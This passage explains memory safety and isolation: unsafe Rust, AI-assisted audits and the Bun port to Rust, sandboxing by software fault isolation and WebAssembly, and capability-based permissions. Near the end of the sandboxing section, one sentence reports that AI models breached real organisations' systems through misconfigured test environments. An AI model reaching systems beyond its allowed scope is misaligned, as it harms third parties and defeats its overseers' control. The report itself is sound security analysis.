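Inside such a block the programmer may do a few extra things, such as follow a raw pointer (an address the borrow checker doesn't track) or call a C function. The other checks stay on, but the programmer must have an argument that the extra operations are safe. In `split_at_mut` they are safe because the function first tests whether the split point lies within the list, and the two halves then share no element.

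That argument has to hold for every caller. According to *deepSURF* (2025), a library function that isn't marked `unsafe` must be safe to call under all circumstances, and if a caller can corrupt memory using only such functions, the bug is in the library. A function that is safe only under certain conditions, such as receiving a valid pointer, must be marked `unsafe`, and those conditions must be stated.

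Library writers can easily get this wrong. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) gives an example from ssh2, a library that lets Rust programs use the C library libssh2. One function returns a string listing the ways a user may log in, but libssh2 frees the string's buffer the next time anyone calls the function. A program that calls it twice and then prints the first result reads freed memory, even if the program forbids unsafe code. If the function had required an exclusive reference to the session for as long as the string was in use, the borrow checker would have rejected the second call.

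*RustGo* (2026) distinguishes out-of-bounds accesses through raw pointers, which happen within unsafe code, from use-after-free errors, which can begin there but surface in safe code.

### What a library with unsafe code has to prove

The proof by progress and preservation doesn't work for such libraries, because their unsafe code doesn't follow the typing rules. *RustBelt* (Ralf Jung, Jacques-Henri Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) instead defines each type's meaning in logic, by describing the memory that a value of the type owns and what other threads may do with that memory. It then proves, for a simplified model of Rust, that the typing rules respect these meanings. Each library must still be shown to meet one requirement, that its functions behave as the meanings of their types specify, even where they use unsafe code. If every such library in a program meets this requirement and the rest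 of the code is safe, the whole program is memory-safe.

One such obligation comes with the mutex, a lock that lets several threads take turns changing a shared value. This seems to break Rust's second rule, because the value changes while many threads hold a reference to it. The library's writers must prove that only one thread at a time can access the value.

Jung and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to check their proofs for several of the standard library's most important types. The proof for the mutex failed at first, which led them to a bug. A thread that holds the mutex's lock has a token called a guard, and Rust let threads share guards in some cases where the value inside the mutex wasn't safe to share. Two threads could then change the same data at once, in code with no `unsafe` block. Rust's developers fixed this in 2017. The model leaves out parts of Rust, including traits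 (its system of shared interfaces), and most libraries that use `unsafe` have no such proof.

### How much unsafe code there is, and what goes wrong in it

*Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025) cites a survey in which roughly a quarter of Rust programs contained unsafe code, while about half of all libraries used it or depended on a library that did. Among the 500 most popular libraries the figure was 60%. Most use it sparingly, with 90% having fewer than 11 unsafe blocks. The same work cites two studies of known vulnerabilities, in which every memory-safety flaw since Rust's first stable release involved unsafe code. (Rust's compiler has bugs of its own, including in the type and borrow checks.)

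*UnsafeChecker* (2026) describes a tool that analyzed more than 100,000 Rust libraries in two days. People then checked a random sample of about 10,000 libraries, found 114 bugs in 83 of them, and confirmed the bugs with Miri, an interpreter that detects violations of Rust's rules. That is fewer than one library in a hundred, but the true share could be higher because the tool may have missed some bugs.

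Libraries that wrap C or C++ code did much worse. Momeu and Sen had AI agents audit 16 widely used libraries of this kind and confirmed 225 bugs that cause undefined behaviour, meaning that the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. Some of these bugs break Rust's rules about references without corrupting memory under current compilers. The median audit cost less than $50. Independent agents reran a demonstration for nearly all the findings, and maintainers have fixed 26 of the 83 reported to them.

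There are probably more defects. In a separate experiment, Momeu and Sen ran 24 audits of a single library, git2, and found 51 distinct defects that nobody had made public. Fifteen of these appeared in only one audit each. The agents also missed most cases in which an unsafe function's stated conditions were incomplete, even when asked to look for them.

Stating those conditions more precisely would help both human and automated reviewers. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025) proposes a fixed set of labels for them that a tool can read and check. The labels cover 96.1% of the unsafe functions in the standard library, and the work led to corrected documentation for 27 of those functions. The labels are far from a proof, but they give a reviewer a list of conditions to check wherever the code calls an unsafe function.

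### Android's vulnerabilities since the move to Rust

The most cited evidence that memory-safe languages reduce vulnerabilities in practice comes from Google's Android team. ThreatDown reports that Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, and that their share of all vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. By 2024 there were fewer than 50, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025, with a few weeks of the year left.

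The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, so their share didn't drop merely because other kinds became more common. Rust may not be the only reason. Google also hardened Android's memory allocator over this period, and its engineers wrote less new C++. Google had found earlier that memory bugs are concentrated in new code and become rarer as code ages, so the old C++ would have improved by itself once people stopped adding to it.

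Comparing vulnerabilities per line of code is more direct. Google knew of one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The ratio is about 5,000 to 1, which Vander Stoep describes as a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

A rate estimated from one bug is imprecise. If such bugs turn up independently, one in 5 million lines is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines (the top of a 95% interval). That is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++, so luck can't explain the gap.

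Part of the gap could exist because researchers have had many years to find bugs in Android's C and C++, and much less time for the Rust, most of which is recent. But new code usually has more bugs than old code. Teams also didn't choose languages at random, and may have picked Rust for parts that were easier to write cleanly. All the figures are Google's own. It is implausible that these biases combined to produce a factor of several hundred, but the exact factor is not very reliable.

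The one bug was CVE-2025-48530, a buffer overflow in the unsafe code of CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library. Google found it before any public release. It would have been hard to exploit anyway, because Android's allocator places inaccessible pages of memory next to large blocks, and an overflow that reaches one of these pages crashes the program.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had as many vulnerabilities per line as C and C++ code, they would contain around 200, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests this is because unsafe blocks keep most of Rust's checks, are small enough to reason about, and get closer attention from reviewers.

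Google's figure can be reconciled with Momeu and Sen's 225 bugs in 16 libraries because the two counts measure different things. Momeu and Sen counted library functions that some program could misuse, even if no existing program does, whereas Google counted vulnerabilities in one product. Google's figure also predates cheap audits by AI agents, and a similar search of Android's unsafe code could well raise it.

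Google also compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of its developers. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. This comparison is fairer than the one between new Rust and historical C++, though the developers still chose which language to use for each task. It suggests at least that the stricter checks didn't slow Google's developers down overall.

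### Types that stop injection

Types can rule out other flaws too, if a library's designer chooses them for the purpose. Suppose the upload service lets customers search for a photo by name, and builds the database command by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT * FROM photos WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

If a customer types `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, the command's condition becomes true for every photo, so the database returns everyone's photos. This is an injection flaw, in which text that should have been data becomes part of a command. A memory-safe language doesn't prevent it, because the compiler treats both the command and the customer's input as text.

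Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, has argued since the 2010s that the database function should prevent SQL injection, so that programmers don't have to remember to guard against it each time. The function should refuse ordinary text and accept only a separate type, say `Query`, that code can build only from text a programmer wrote out in the source. The programmer writes `name = ?` in the command and passes the customer's text separately, and the database treats that text as data whatever it contains.

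A Google library for the programming language Go uses a text type that other code cannot name. Go automatically converts a literal in the source to this type, but not a variable, so a program that tries to pass the joined text above doesn't compile. The type check therefore certifies that no command contains a customer's text, provided the library is correct and nobody bypasses it.

Web pages have the same problem with HTML. If a service pastes a photo's caption into a page and the caption contains a script, the script runs in the browser of anyone who views the page, which is called cross-site scripting. Google's frameworks use a type for safe HTML, which comes from templates that neutralise any markup in the customer's text. Trusted Types, which Google's Chrome browser has supported since 2020, moves part of the check into the browser. Wherever text could turn into a running script, a site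 can tell the browser to accept only objects made by the site's approved functions. This check happens while the page runs, so a mistake shows up as a broken feature instead of a compiler error.

These designs also need to allow exceptions. Some programs have a good reason to turn stored text into HTML, such as an editor whose output another component has already cleaned. Google provides special functions for this and requires a security review of each call, so reviewers can check a short list of places instead of every line that handles text.

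In a 2024 paper on secure design, Kern reported that hundreds of Google's web applications built on such frameworks together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. Google is again reporting on itself, and it gives no comparison with similar applications that did not use the types. But it pays outsiders who find these flaws, so the count is unlikely to be low only because nobody looked.

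The property is still narrow, because `DELETE FROM photos` is a valid `Query`, and so is a command that fetches another customer's pictures.

### Moving old code: the port of Bun

Google got its results mainly by writing new code in Rust and leaving most of the old code alone. Rewriting a large program has usually cost too much, but a recent port suggests that AI models may change this.

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which, like C, leaves programmers to free memory themselves, and they kept having to fix use-after-free bugs and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has a conflict of interest.

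Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy would translate a file, and two others would look for mistakes. Those two saw only the result and were told to assume it was wrong. The first full compilation gave about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided up. The work before the merge cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

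Bun's tests helped greatly because they are in TypeScript and run the same way whatever language Bun is written in. The Rust version passed the whole suite of more than a million checks on all platforms, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed.

Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place the Zig code called a function inside an assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition fails. Rust's release builds leave out its version of that assertion, so they also left out the call, even though the types were correct in both versions.

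Bun's port from Zig to Rust carried over an off-by-one error in an array index. When real projects triggered it, the Rust version crashed. Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux would instead have written past the end of the array, which an attacker might have been able to exploit.

The agents translated the Zig code closely and didn't restructure it to suit Rust, so a lot of it needed unsafe blocks. In July 2026 these blocks held about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or 3.5%, which is close to Android's 4%. Of the blocks, 78% were a single line, typically a call to a C library or a pointer that came from C++.

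Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated in May, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 of them could become safe code. It also listed functions that were not marked unsafe but still let safe code cause undefined behaviour, so the compiler's approval of the surrounding code did not guarantee its safety. The audit put fixing these functions first, even though doing so would not reduce the number of unsafe blocks.

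Sumner gives an example of a memory error that the compiler didn't catch. To close a connection, the new code passed a pointer to libuv, a C library that keeps the pointer briefly and frees the memory later. But Rust freed the same memory at the end of the block, when its owner went out of scope. This left libuv with a pointer to freed memory, which it would then have freed again. The borrow checker doesn't track what a C library does with a pointer. One of the reviewing agents caught the mistake before the merge.

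In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, the last Zig version of Bun ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory, while the Rust version used 609. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found that the Rust version better handled the failures Prisma had been seeing, but said the unsafe code still needed auditing.

Bun shipped the Rust code in version 1.4 in August 2026. A month later, version 1.4.1 fixed 202 more issues, including several memory errors. In one, passing certain data to another thread could make Bun free memory that was still in use. Bun's developers don't say whether the fault lay in the Rust code or in the C++ that makes up a good part of the program. Either way, the finished program wasn't yet memory-safe, and it won't be while it relies on large C and C++ libraries.

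### TRACTOR and the problem of equivalence

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wants to automate such translations for old C code. Its TRACTOR programme aims for code as good as a skilled Rust developer would write, according to the programme's page, *Translating All C to Rust*. This goal matters because a translator could produce valid Rust by putting everything into unsafe blocks, which would rule out almost no flaws. DARPA is funding combinations of program analysis and language models, and a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that a team from four universities received $5 million to build tools that convert C safely and verifiably.

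The more closely a Rust translation follows the original C, the easier it is to believe that the two behave alike, but the more unsafe code remains. To remove that code, the translator has to reorganise which parts of the program own which data, and each change could alter what the program does.

The compiler certifies that the safe parts of the new program are memory-safe, but it has no access to the old program, so it can't check whether the two behave the same. Bun's developers relied on tests for that, and the 19 regressions got past more than a million checks. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes work at Intel on large-scale equivalence testing. Certifying that there are no differences, though, would require a proof that the two programs are equivalent.

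### What memory-safe code still gets wrong

A program written entirely in safe Rust can still leak memory, wait forever on a lock or crash. It can also have logic or authorisation flaws, which in any language can make a program do the wrong thing without reporting an error.

Bun 1.4.1 fixed one such flaw in `fetch`, the function that programs use to request a web page. When `fetch` opens an encrypted connection, it checks the server's certificate (here a digital identity document) to confirm that it has reached the right site. Before the fix, if the program had set a Host header, `fetch` compared the certificate with the name in that header, when it should have used the host name in the web address.

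Many proxies copy this header from their users' requests, so a user could choose which name the proxy checked. A server with a valid certificate for another site could then pass for the right one. Bun called this an insecure default and urged affected applications to upgrade.

The code accessed only memory it was allowed to use. Both names were text, so the compiler accepted either one. A designer could have given names from the address and names from a header different types, and made the certificate check accept only the address type. The compiler would then have rejected the mistake, but someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

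## Can code be run safely without showing that it has no flaws?

Memory-safe languages and types help only with code written or rewritten to use them. The upload service makes its thumbnails with an image library, and one such library, libvips, which has the corrupted-pointer bug, is written in C. The company could wait for a rewrite in Rust, or it could run the existing library, flaws included, inside a sandbox that keeps it from accessing the rest of the service's memory.

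The sandbox replaces the claim that a library is harmless with the claim that the library cannot touch memory outside its own region. The second claim can be true no matter how many bugs the library has, and a short program can check it.

Operating systems already offer one such enclosure, the process. Each process has its own memory, and the hardware stops it from accessing another process's memory, but switching between processes is slow. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, measured a round trip between two processes at 205 microseconds on a workstation of the time, compared with 0.1 microseconds for an ordinary function call. They proposed keeping the untrusted code (the guest) in the same process as the program that uses it (the host) and confining it with a few extra instructions. A call into the guest then took about 1.1 microseconds.

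### Masking addresses and restricting jumps

In software fault isolation, the guest gets a region of memory whose addresses all begin with the same digits. Suppose addresses have eight hexadecimal digits and the guest's data occupies 2A000000 to 2AFFFFFF. Before each instruction that writes to an address computed at run time, the compiler inserts two instructions. The first sets the top two digits of the address to 00, and the second sets them to 2A.

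| Address the guest computes | After clearing the top digits | After setting them |
|---|---|---|
| 2A001234 (inside) | 00001234 | 2A001234 |
| 7F001234 (outside) | 00001234 | 2A001234 |

A correct address comes out unchanged, and a stray one turns into an address inside the region. The masking doesn't detect the error, so a guest with a stray pointer overwrites some of its own data and keeps running. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that compares the digits and stops the guest if they differ. This version helps programmers find the bug but takes four instructions.

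A hostile guest could skip the masking by jumping straight to the write. The write therefore takes its address from a dedicated register, a slot in the processor that only the inserted instructions may change. After such a jump, the register still holds an address that an earlier masking produced, so the write lands in the region. Jumping to the instruction that sets the digits to 2A is also harmless, because they are already 2A.

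The guest's code sits in a separate region that the guest can't write to, so the guest can't change its instructions after the host has checked them. The compiler masks computed jumps, whose targets the guest calculates as it runs, so that they stay in the code region. The guest can leave that region only through a jump table, a read-only list of entry points that the host has approved.

Many write instructions also add a small constant to the register, up to about 64,000 in either direction on the MIPS processors that Wahbe and colleagues used. Masking the sum would have taken another instruction, so they instead left a guard zone at each end of the region, a range of addresses with no memory mapped to them. If an access lands there, the hardware stops the guest.

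### Why the host doesn't have to trust the compiler

A hostile author could leave the masking out, so the host runs a verifier over the machine code when it loads the guest. The verifier confirms that every write or jump whose target it can't determine in advance uses a dedicated register. It also confirms that whenever the code changes such a register, it masks the new value before using the register or jumping elsewhere. The verifier rejects code that fails either check.

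The masked code is its own certificate and needs no attached proof. The verifier rejects most of what an ordinary compiler produces, including many programs that would never leave their allotted memory, but the program's author can usually fix this by recompiling with a compiler that adds the masks.

Masking writes and jumps slowed Wahbe and colleagues' test programs by about 4% on average. Masking only these operations protects the host from damage, but the guest can still read the host's memory, including passwords. Masking reads as well increased the slowdown to 22% on one machine and 18% on the other. Wahbe and colleagues also isolated add-on code in the database POSTGRES, where the host and guest call each other constantly. Four queries took between 1.7% and 5.7% longer with this isolation, and they estimated that separate processes would have added 19% to 39%.

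### Native Client and a checker with a proof

Google's Native Client, introduced in 2009, used software fault isolation to run machine code from websites inside the Chrome browser. Most of its users had x86 processors, and McCamant and Morrisett had pointed out in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the 1993 version of the technique doesn't work on those.

x86 instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts. The bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 load a number into a register. If the processor starts one byte later, it runs CD 80, which on Linux is a call to the operating system. A verifier that reads the code from the beginning would decode only the harmless load and miss the call.

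Native Client's solution, which builds on McCamant and Morrisett's work, divides the code into 32-byte blocks. Every block must start with a new instruction, and the mask on a computed jump rounds its target down to the start of a block. The mask and the jump must share a block, so no computed jump can land between them. A direct jump must go to the start of an instruction that the verifier has read.

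These rules are easy to state, but implementing them for x86 is error-prone. Google held a contest to attack Native Client, and the contestants found exploitable bugs in its verifier. In 2012, Morrisett, Tan and colleagues responded with *RockSalt*, a replacement verifier with a machine-checked proof. They described the instructions in Coq and proved that if the verifier accepts a program, the program reads and writes only its data regions and never leaves its code region. The proof uses an invariant that each accepted instruction or mask-and-jump pair preserves.

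RockSalt checked a program compiled from 200,000 lines of C in 0.24 seconds, while Google's checker took 0.90 seconds. RockSalt didn't support floating-point instructions, which accounts for part of the difference in size between the two checkers. Morrisett and colleagues translated the proved checker into C by hand, so a mistake in the translation could have invalidated the guarantee. They compared the C version with Google's checker on more than two thousand small programs, and both gave the same result every time.

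The theorem is about a model of the processor. An article from Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences compares this to predicting an object's path from Newton's laws, where the prediction is only as good as the laws, even if the mathematics is perfect. Morrisett and colleagues tested their model against real chips. They also found a mistake in the model when they couldn't prove that every string of bytes decodes to at most one instruction. They had copied one bit of an instruction's encoding incorrectly.

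### WebAssembly's memory bounds

In 2017 Google announced that it would phase out most of Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a bytecode that all the main browsers support. The host compiles the guest's bytecode to machine code. The network companies Fastly and Cloudflare use WebAssembly outside the browser to run many customers' programs in one process. Firefox uses it to confine C libraries like the one that makes the thumbnails.

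The guest never handles a machine address. In the standard design, it gives a 32-bit index into its own memory, and the instruction may add a fixed 32-bit offset. The compiled code then accesses

address = base + index + offset,

where the base is the start of the guest's memory. The index and the offset are each between 0 and 2^32 − 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2^33 − 2.

Johnson, Thien and colleagues describe in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (2021; Russian for "trust, but verify") how Fastly's compiler Lucet used this. It reserved 8 GB (2^33 bytes) of addresses for each guest. The lower 4 GB could hold the guest's data, and the upper 4 GB was a guard region.

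| Index | Offset | Sum | Where the access starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72 | 1,072 | usable memory |
| 4,294,967,295 | 0 | 4,294,967,295 | last byte of the usable 4 GB |
| 4,294,967,295 | 1 | 4,294,967,296 | first byte of the guard region |
| 4,294,967,295 | 4,294,967,295 | 8,589,934,590 | second-to-last byte of the guard region |

Every access starts inside the reserved range, whatever the index and offset, so the compiled code doesn't have to compare the index with a limit. The guard region reserves addresses but takes up no physical memory.

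An instruction can access several bytes at once, so an eight-byte write starting at the address in the last row would extend six bytes beyond the reserved range. The write is still harmless if the processor checks all of it before changing anything, or if the next few addresses are also empty.

The arithmetic also depends on the index being below 2^32. Modern processors have 64-bit registers, so the compiler has to make sure the upper half of the register holding the index is zero. WebAssembly now offers 64-bit memories for programs that need more than 4 GB. No reserved range could cover every 64-bit index, so for these memories the compiler has to insert an explicit comparison.

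### Checking the compiler's output

WebAssembly's designers made the bytecode easy to check, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Compilers rearrange code to speed it up, and they may move or delete a safety check that looks redundant. In the Lucet compiler, a step that moves calculations out of loops once broke the isolation, and a malicious guest program could have read any memory in the process.

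Johnson and colleagues therefore built VeriWasm, which checks the machine code that Lucet produces. It tracks which registers hold the base and which certainly hold a number below 2^32. It accepts a memory access only if the address is the base plus such numbers. It applies similar rules to the stack, global variables and jumps.

Johnson and colleagues tried VeriWasm on 11 known bugs from Lucet and earlier sandboxing systems, and it caught all of them. It also accepted all 119 real and benchmark programs they tested, including 103 that Fastly's customers were running. Half of the programs took less than about two seconds to check, though one took three minutes. They also ran it on the compiled versions of 22 million randomly generated programs and found no new bug in Lucet. Through their Coq proof, they did find gaps in VeriWasm itself. For example, an early version assumed that a function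 would restore certain registers before returning, which a hostile function need not do.

*Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) returns to the 1993 approach, on ARM processors. Its system, LFI, gives each guest a 4 GB region that starts at a multiple of 4 GB. A single ARM instruction can then replace the upper half of any address with the upper half of the region's starting address. Many reads and writes can do this as part of the access, with no extra overhead. On 14 standard benchmarks, the slowdown averaged 6% to 7% when reads, writes and jumps were all confined, and about 1% when reads were not. On the seven benchmarks that WebAssembly could also run, LFI's overhead was less than half that of the WebAssembly systems.

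LFI's verifier is now only a list of permitted instructions, which a guest may use in any order. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, took advantage of this to prove it sound. An ARM instruction is 32 bits long, so there are 2^32 possible patterns, about 4.3 billion. They ran the verifier on every one. For each pattern it accepted, a solver had to show two things about a guest whose registers satisfy the invariant:

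- the instruction cannot successfully read, write or execute anything outside the region
- afterwards, either the guest has stopped or the invariant still holds.

If every permitted instruction passes, so does every program of any length made of them. The check took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two memory layouts. It found no bugs in the verifier, but it revealed missing details in the written specification. Earlier versions of the verifier had bugs because some permitted instructions changed registers that LFI's developers hadn't expected them to change.

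| Checker | Size | What the proof covers | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Client's original | about 600 statements of C | nothing | the whole checker |
| RockSalt | about 80 lines in Coq, under 100 in C | the Coq version, for a model of x86 | the translation to C, the model, the loading of the program |
| VeriWasm | about 3,000 lines of Rust | the analysis, for a simplified machine language | the translation into that language, the runtime |
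| LFI | about 300 lines of Rust, plus a disassembler and other parts | every permitted ARM instruction | Arm's description of the processor, the solver, the runtime |

The runtime is the part of the host that sets up the guest's memory and answers its calls. None of these proofs covers it.

### What a guest can still do

Suppose an attacker takes control of the image library by uploading a photograph that triggers its bug. In a working sandbox, the attacker can't reach the service's passwords or the customer database. But Sotoudeh and Yedidia stress that a guest may do anything inside its region, including overrunning its own arrays, so the attacker can still make the library return a wrong thumbnail, or none.

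If the company uses one sandbox for all customers, the hijacked library can also keep a copy of one customer's photograph and put it in another customer's thumbnail, because both photographs passed through its region legitimately. Using a fresh sandbox for each upload prevents this.

A guest can misuse the calls it is allowed to make. Wahbe and colleagues give the example of a guest that closes or deletes files the rest of the application needs. Their design sends every such request to trusted code that decides whether to allow it, so the protection depends on which calls that code allows. They also suggest a timer, because a guest can loop forever without breaking any rule about memory.

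The host can also mishandle what the guest returns. Suppose the library returns the thumbnail's memory address, and the host copies the bytes from there without checking the address. A hijacked library can return an address in the host's own memory. Because the host's reads are not masked, it then copies its own secrets into a picture that the attacker can download. The company has to treat everything that comes out of the sandbox as untrusted input.

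A guest may also extract secrets without reading them directly, by using timing or the processor's predictions about which instructions come next. Taram, Rudek and colleagues list attacks that exploit these predictions, known as Spectre attacks, among the weaknesses of software fault isolation.

### Twelve advisories for one runtime

Wasmtime is one of the most widely used WebAssembly runtimes outside browsers. Its maintainers write it in Rust, test it continuously with fuzzers, and have formally verified part of its main compiler, Cranelift. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) nevertheless announced fixes for 12 vulnerabilities on one day, three times as many as in all of 2025. The maintainers had found 11 of the 12 in three weeks with the help of AI models.

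Two of the bugs were critical and could let a guest escape the sandbox. The others mostly let a guest crash the host or exposed small amounts of data. One of the minor bugs could leak data between guests, which matters to anyone who relies on giving each customer a fresh sandbox.

Six of the 11 bugs, including both critical ones, were in Wasmtime's compilers. In 2024 Yedidia had written that Cranelift had no known compilation errors that threatened security. A sound check of the finished machine code, as in VeriWasm or LFI, would by definition have rejected any program that such an error allowed to escape the sandbox. The Bytecode Alliance's list of existing safeguards includes no such check, so Wasmtime's users had to trust the compilers. Three more bugs were in code that passes text between guests. The host itself handles guest-supplied data there, so a check on the guest's code wouldn't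 have caught them.

The critical bug in Cranelift was in its rules for translating code to machine instructions. Researchers had verified an older version of these rules, but nobody had updated the verification model when the rules changed. Once the maintainers updated it, the verification flagged the same bug that the AI search had found. They now plan to run the proof automatically on every change to the rules.

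### The boundary and its configuration

According to Julia's *Wasmtime*, a security notice from the Julia programming-language project, that bug affected only ARM machines running guests with 64-bit memories. Even those machines were safe from it if their default protections against Spectre attacks were still on.

Settings can also remove something a proof depends on. WebAssembly's arithmetic relies on the guard region, but Wasmtime lets users turn the guard pages off. NixOS's *Wasmtime segfault or unused out-of-sandbox load with f64.copysign operator on x86-64* describes a bug that could load data from outside the sandbox in that configuration, although the data wouldn't be visible to the guest without another bug. With the guard pages on, the same access would hit an empty address and stop.

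LFI is now part of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, and has similar options. One leaves reads unconfined for speed, which suits a library that the company expects to be buggy but not one that might steal data. LLVM's documentation lists x86-64 processors as supported, but according to a note further down, nobody has implemented confinement of memory accesses for them. The compiler therefore confines little more than the guest's jumps on those processors, and a company that read only the list could wrongly believe it had a sandbox.

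The proofs include such conditions as explicit assumptions. RockSalt's theorem applies if the host loads the program with separate code and data regions. LFI's main proof assumes 4 GB of empty addresses on either side of the guest. But a proof can't ensure that a deployment meets its conditions, and a deployment that meets them all can still undermine the sandbox. If an engineer gives the thumbnail code a database password so that it can record its progress, an attacker who controls that code gets the password even though the memory boundary holds as proved. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a more serious example, in which misconfigured test environments let AI models reach the systems of real organisations.

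A machine can check some claims about a company's configuration. For example, a script could refuse to start the service unless the guard pages are on, reads are confined and the sandbox contains no passwords. It would check only the settings that someone had thought to list, and only on the machine where it ran. The company would have to run it again after every change.

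## How do limited permissions bound the harm that code can do?

The image library only needs to read one photograph and write one small file to make a thumbnail. But on most operating systems, a program normally runs with all the permissions of the user who started it, so the library can open any file that the user can open. Security researchers call this ambient authority. Under the stricter alternative, a program can use a resource only if it holds a capability for that resource.

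### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX and wrote usage statistics to a file there, so the company let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered the whole directory, and let the compiler overwrite the file, so Tymshare lost its billing information.

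It is hard to say what the compiler should have done differently. It could have refused file names in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when programmers wrote the code, and some users might have had a good reason to write there. It could have refused the billing file's name, but SYSX held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own permissions and its user's, but soon found that some applications needed more than two choices. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

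Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had permissions from both Tymshare and the user, but no way to specify whose permission it was using for which file.

With capabilities, the compiler starts with a handle (a capability for one file) to the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a second handle, for the file that should receive it. Each handle both identifies a file and permits writing to it, so the compiler never looks up a file by name. A user who has no handle for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler.

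Programmers can do this on Unix-like systems today. In lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. If the launcher has only the user's permissions, it can't open the billing file, so the compiler never receives it. The compiler should also lose its general permission to write in SYSX, because a bug could otherwise make the compiler use it.

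Path traversal in the upload service is the same kind of accident, because the service uses its own permissions to open whatever file a customer names.

### Rules for reasoning about permissions

Capability systems follow three rules:

- no forging: a program can't build a capability out of data, even if it knows the name or address of the resource
- no amplification: a program can copy or weaken a capability it holds, but can't strengthen it
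- no access without a source: a program holds a capability only if it started with it, created the resource, or received the capability from a program that already had it.

Miller (2006) points out in *Robust Composition* that a program can forge pointers in C++ but not references in Java. Across a network, no compiler or processor protects references from forgery, so his protocol uses a long random number as the reference. A program can't feasibly guess the number, so it has to get it from a program that already has it.

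Miller distinguishes a program's permission, which is what it may do directly, from its authority, which is everything it can bring about, including through other programs. For example, a program without permission to write to the password file can still change it if another program writes whatever the first one sends to that file. Bounding a program's authority therefore requires tracing its connections through other programs.

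If nobody knows how those other programs behave, it is safest to assume they do everything their permissions allow. The answer to "could this program ever affect that file?" is then either a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

### An image converter with two handles

Suppose the upload service starts an image converter with two handles and no other access. One handle only lets the converter read `photo.jpg`, and the other only lets it write `thumb.jpg`. The web server can read `thumb.jpg` and send it to customers' browsers.

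```
converter  -- read -->   photo.jpg
converter  -- write -->  thumb.jpg
web server -- read -->   thumb.jpg
web server -- send -->   customers' browsers
```

The company can work out what the converter might affect without reading its code. The converter starts with two handles. Reading the photograph gives it bytes, and by the first rule it can't turn bytes into a handle. No other program sends it handles, so it never holds more than these two.

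The code can affect the rest of the system only through the thumbnail. The web server reads that file, and if the company knew nothing about the server's code, it would have to answer "maybe" for everything the server can do. Suppose the company has checked that the server only copies the thumbnail's bytes to browsers and never interprets them.

| Could the converter ... | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
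| delete another customer's photograph? | no | no connection leads there |
| change the original photograph? | no | its handle only permits reading |
| send the photograph to a server of its choice? | no | it has no handle for the network |
| produce a false or offensive thumbnail? | maybe | it can write any bytes to the file |
| hide the photograph's location data in the thumbnail? | maybe | it reads one file and writes the other |
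| attack a customer's browser with a malformed image? | maybe | browsers process the thumbnail |

Each "no" holds for every program that could run in the converter's place, including one an attacker has taken over. A script can confirm the list of handles when the converter starts. The answers would change if a programmer, to save effort, passed a handle for reading and writing the whole upload folder, because the converter could then delete other customers' photographs.

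Miller's analysis leaves out hidden channels, such as signals sent through timing.

### Capabilities in the processor

An operating system can enforce these rules for files, but inside a C program a pointer is a plain number that the program can change. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces pointers with capabilities. Each capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may access, and a set of permissions. The processor also keeps a one-bit tag that marks the capability as genuine. If a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and the program can no longer use the result to access memory.

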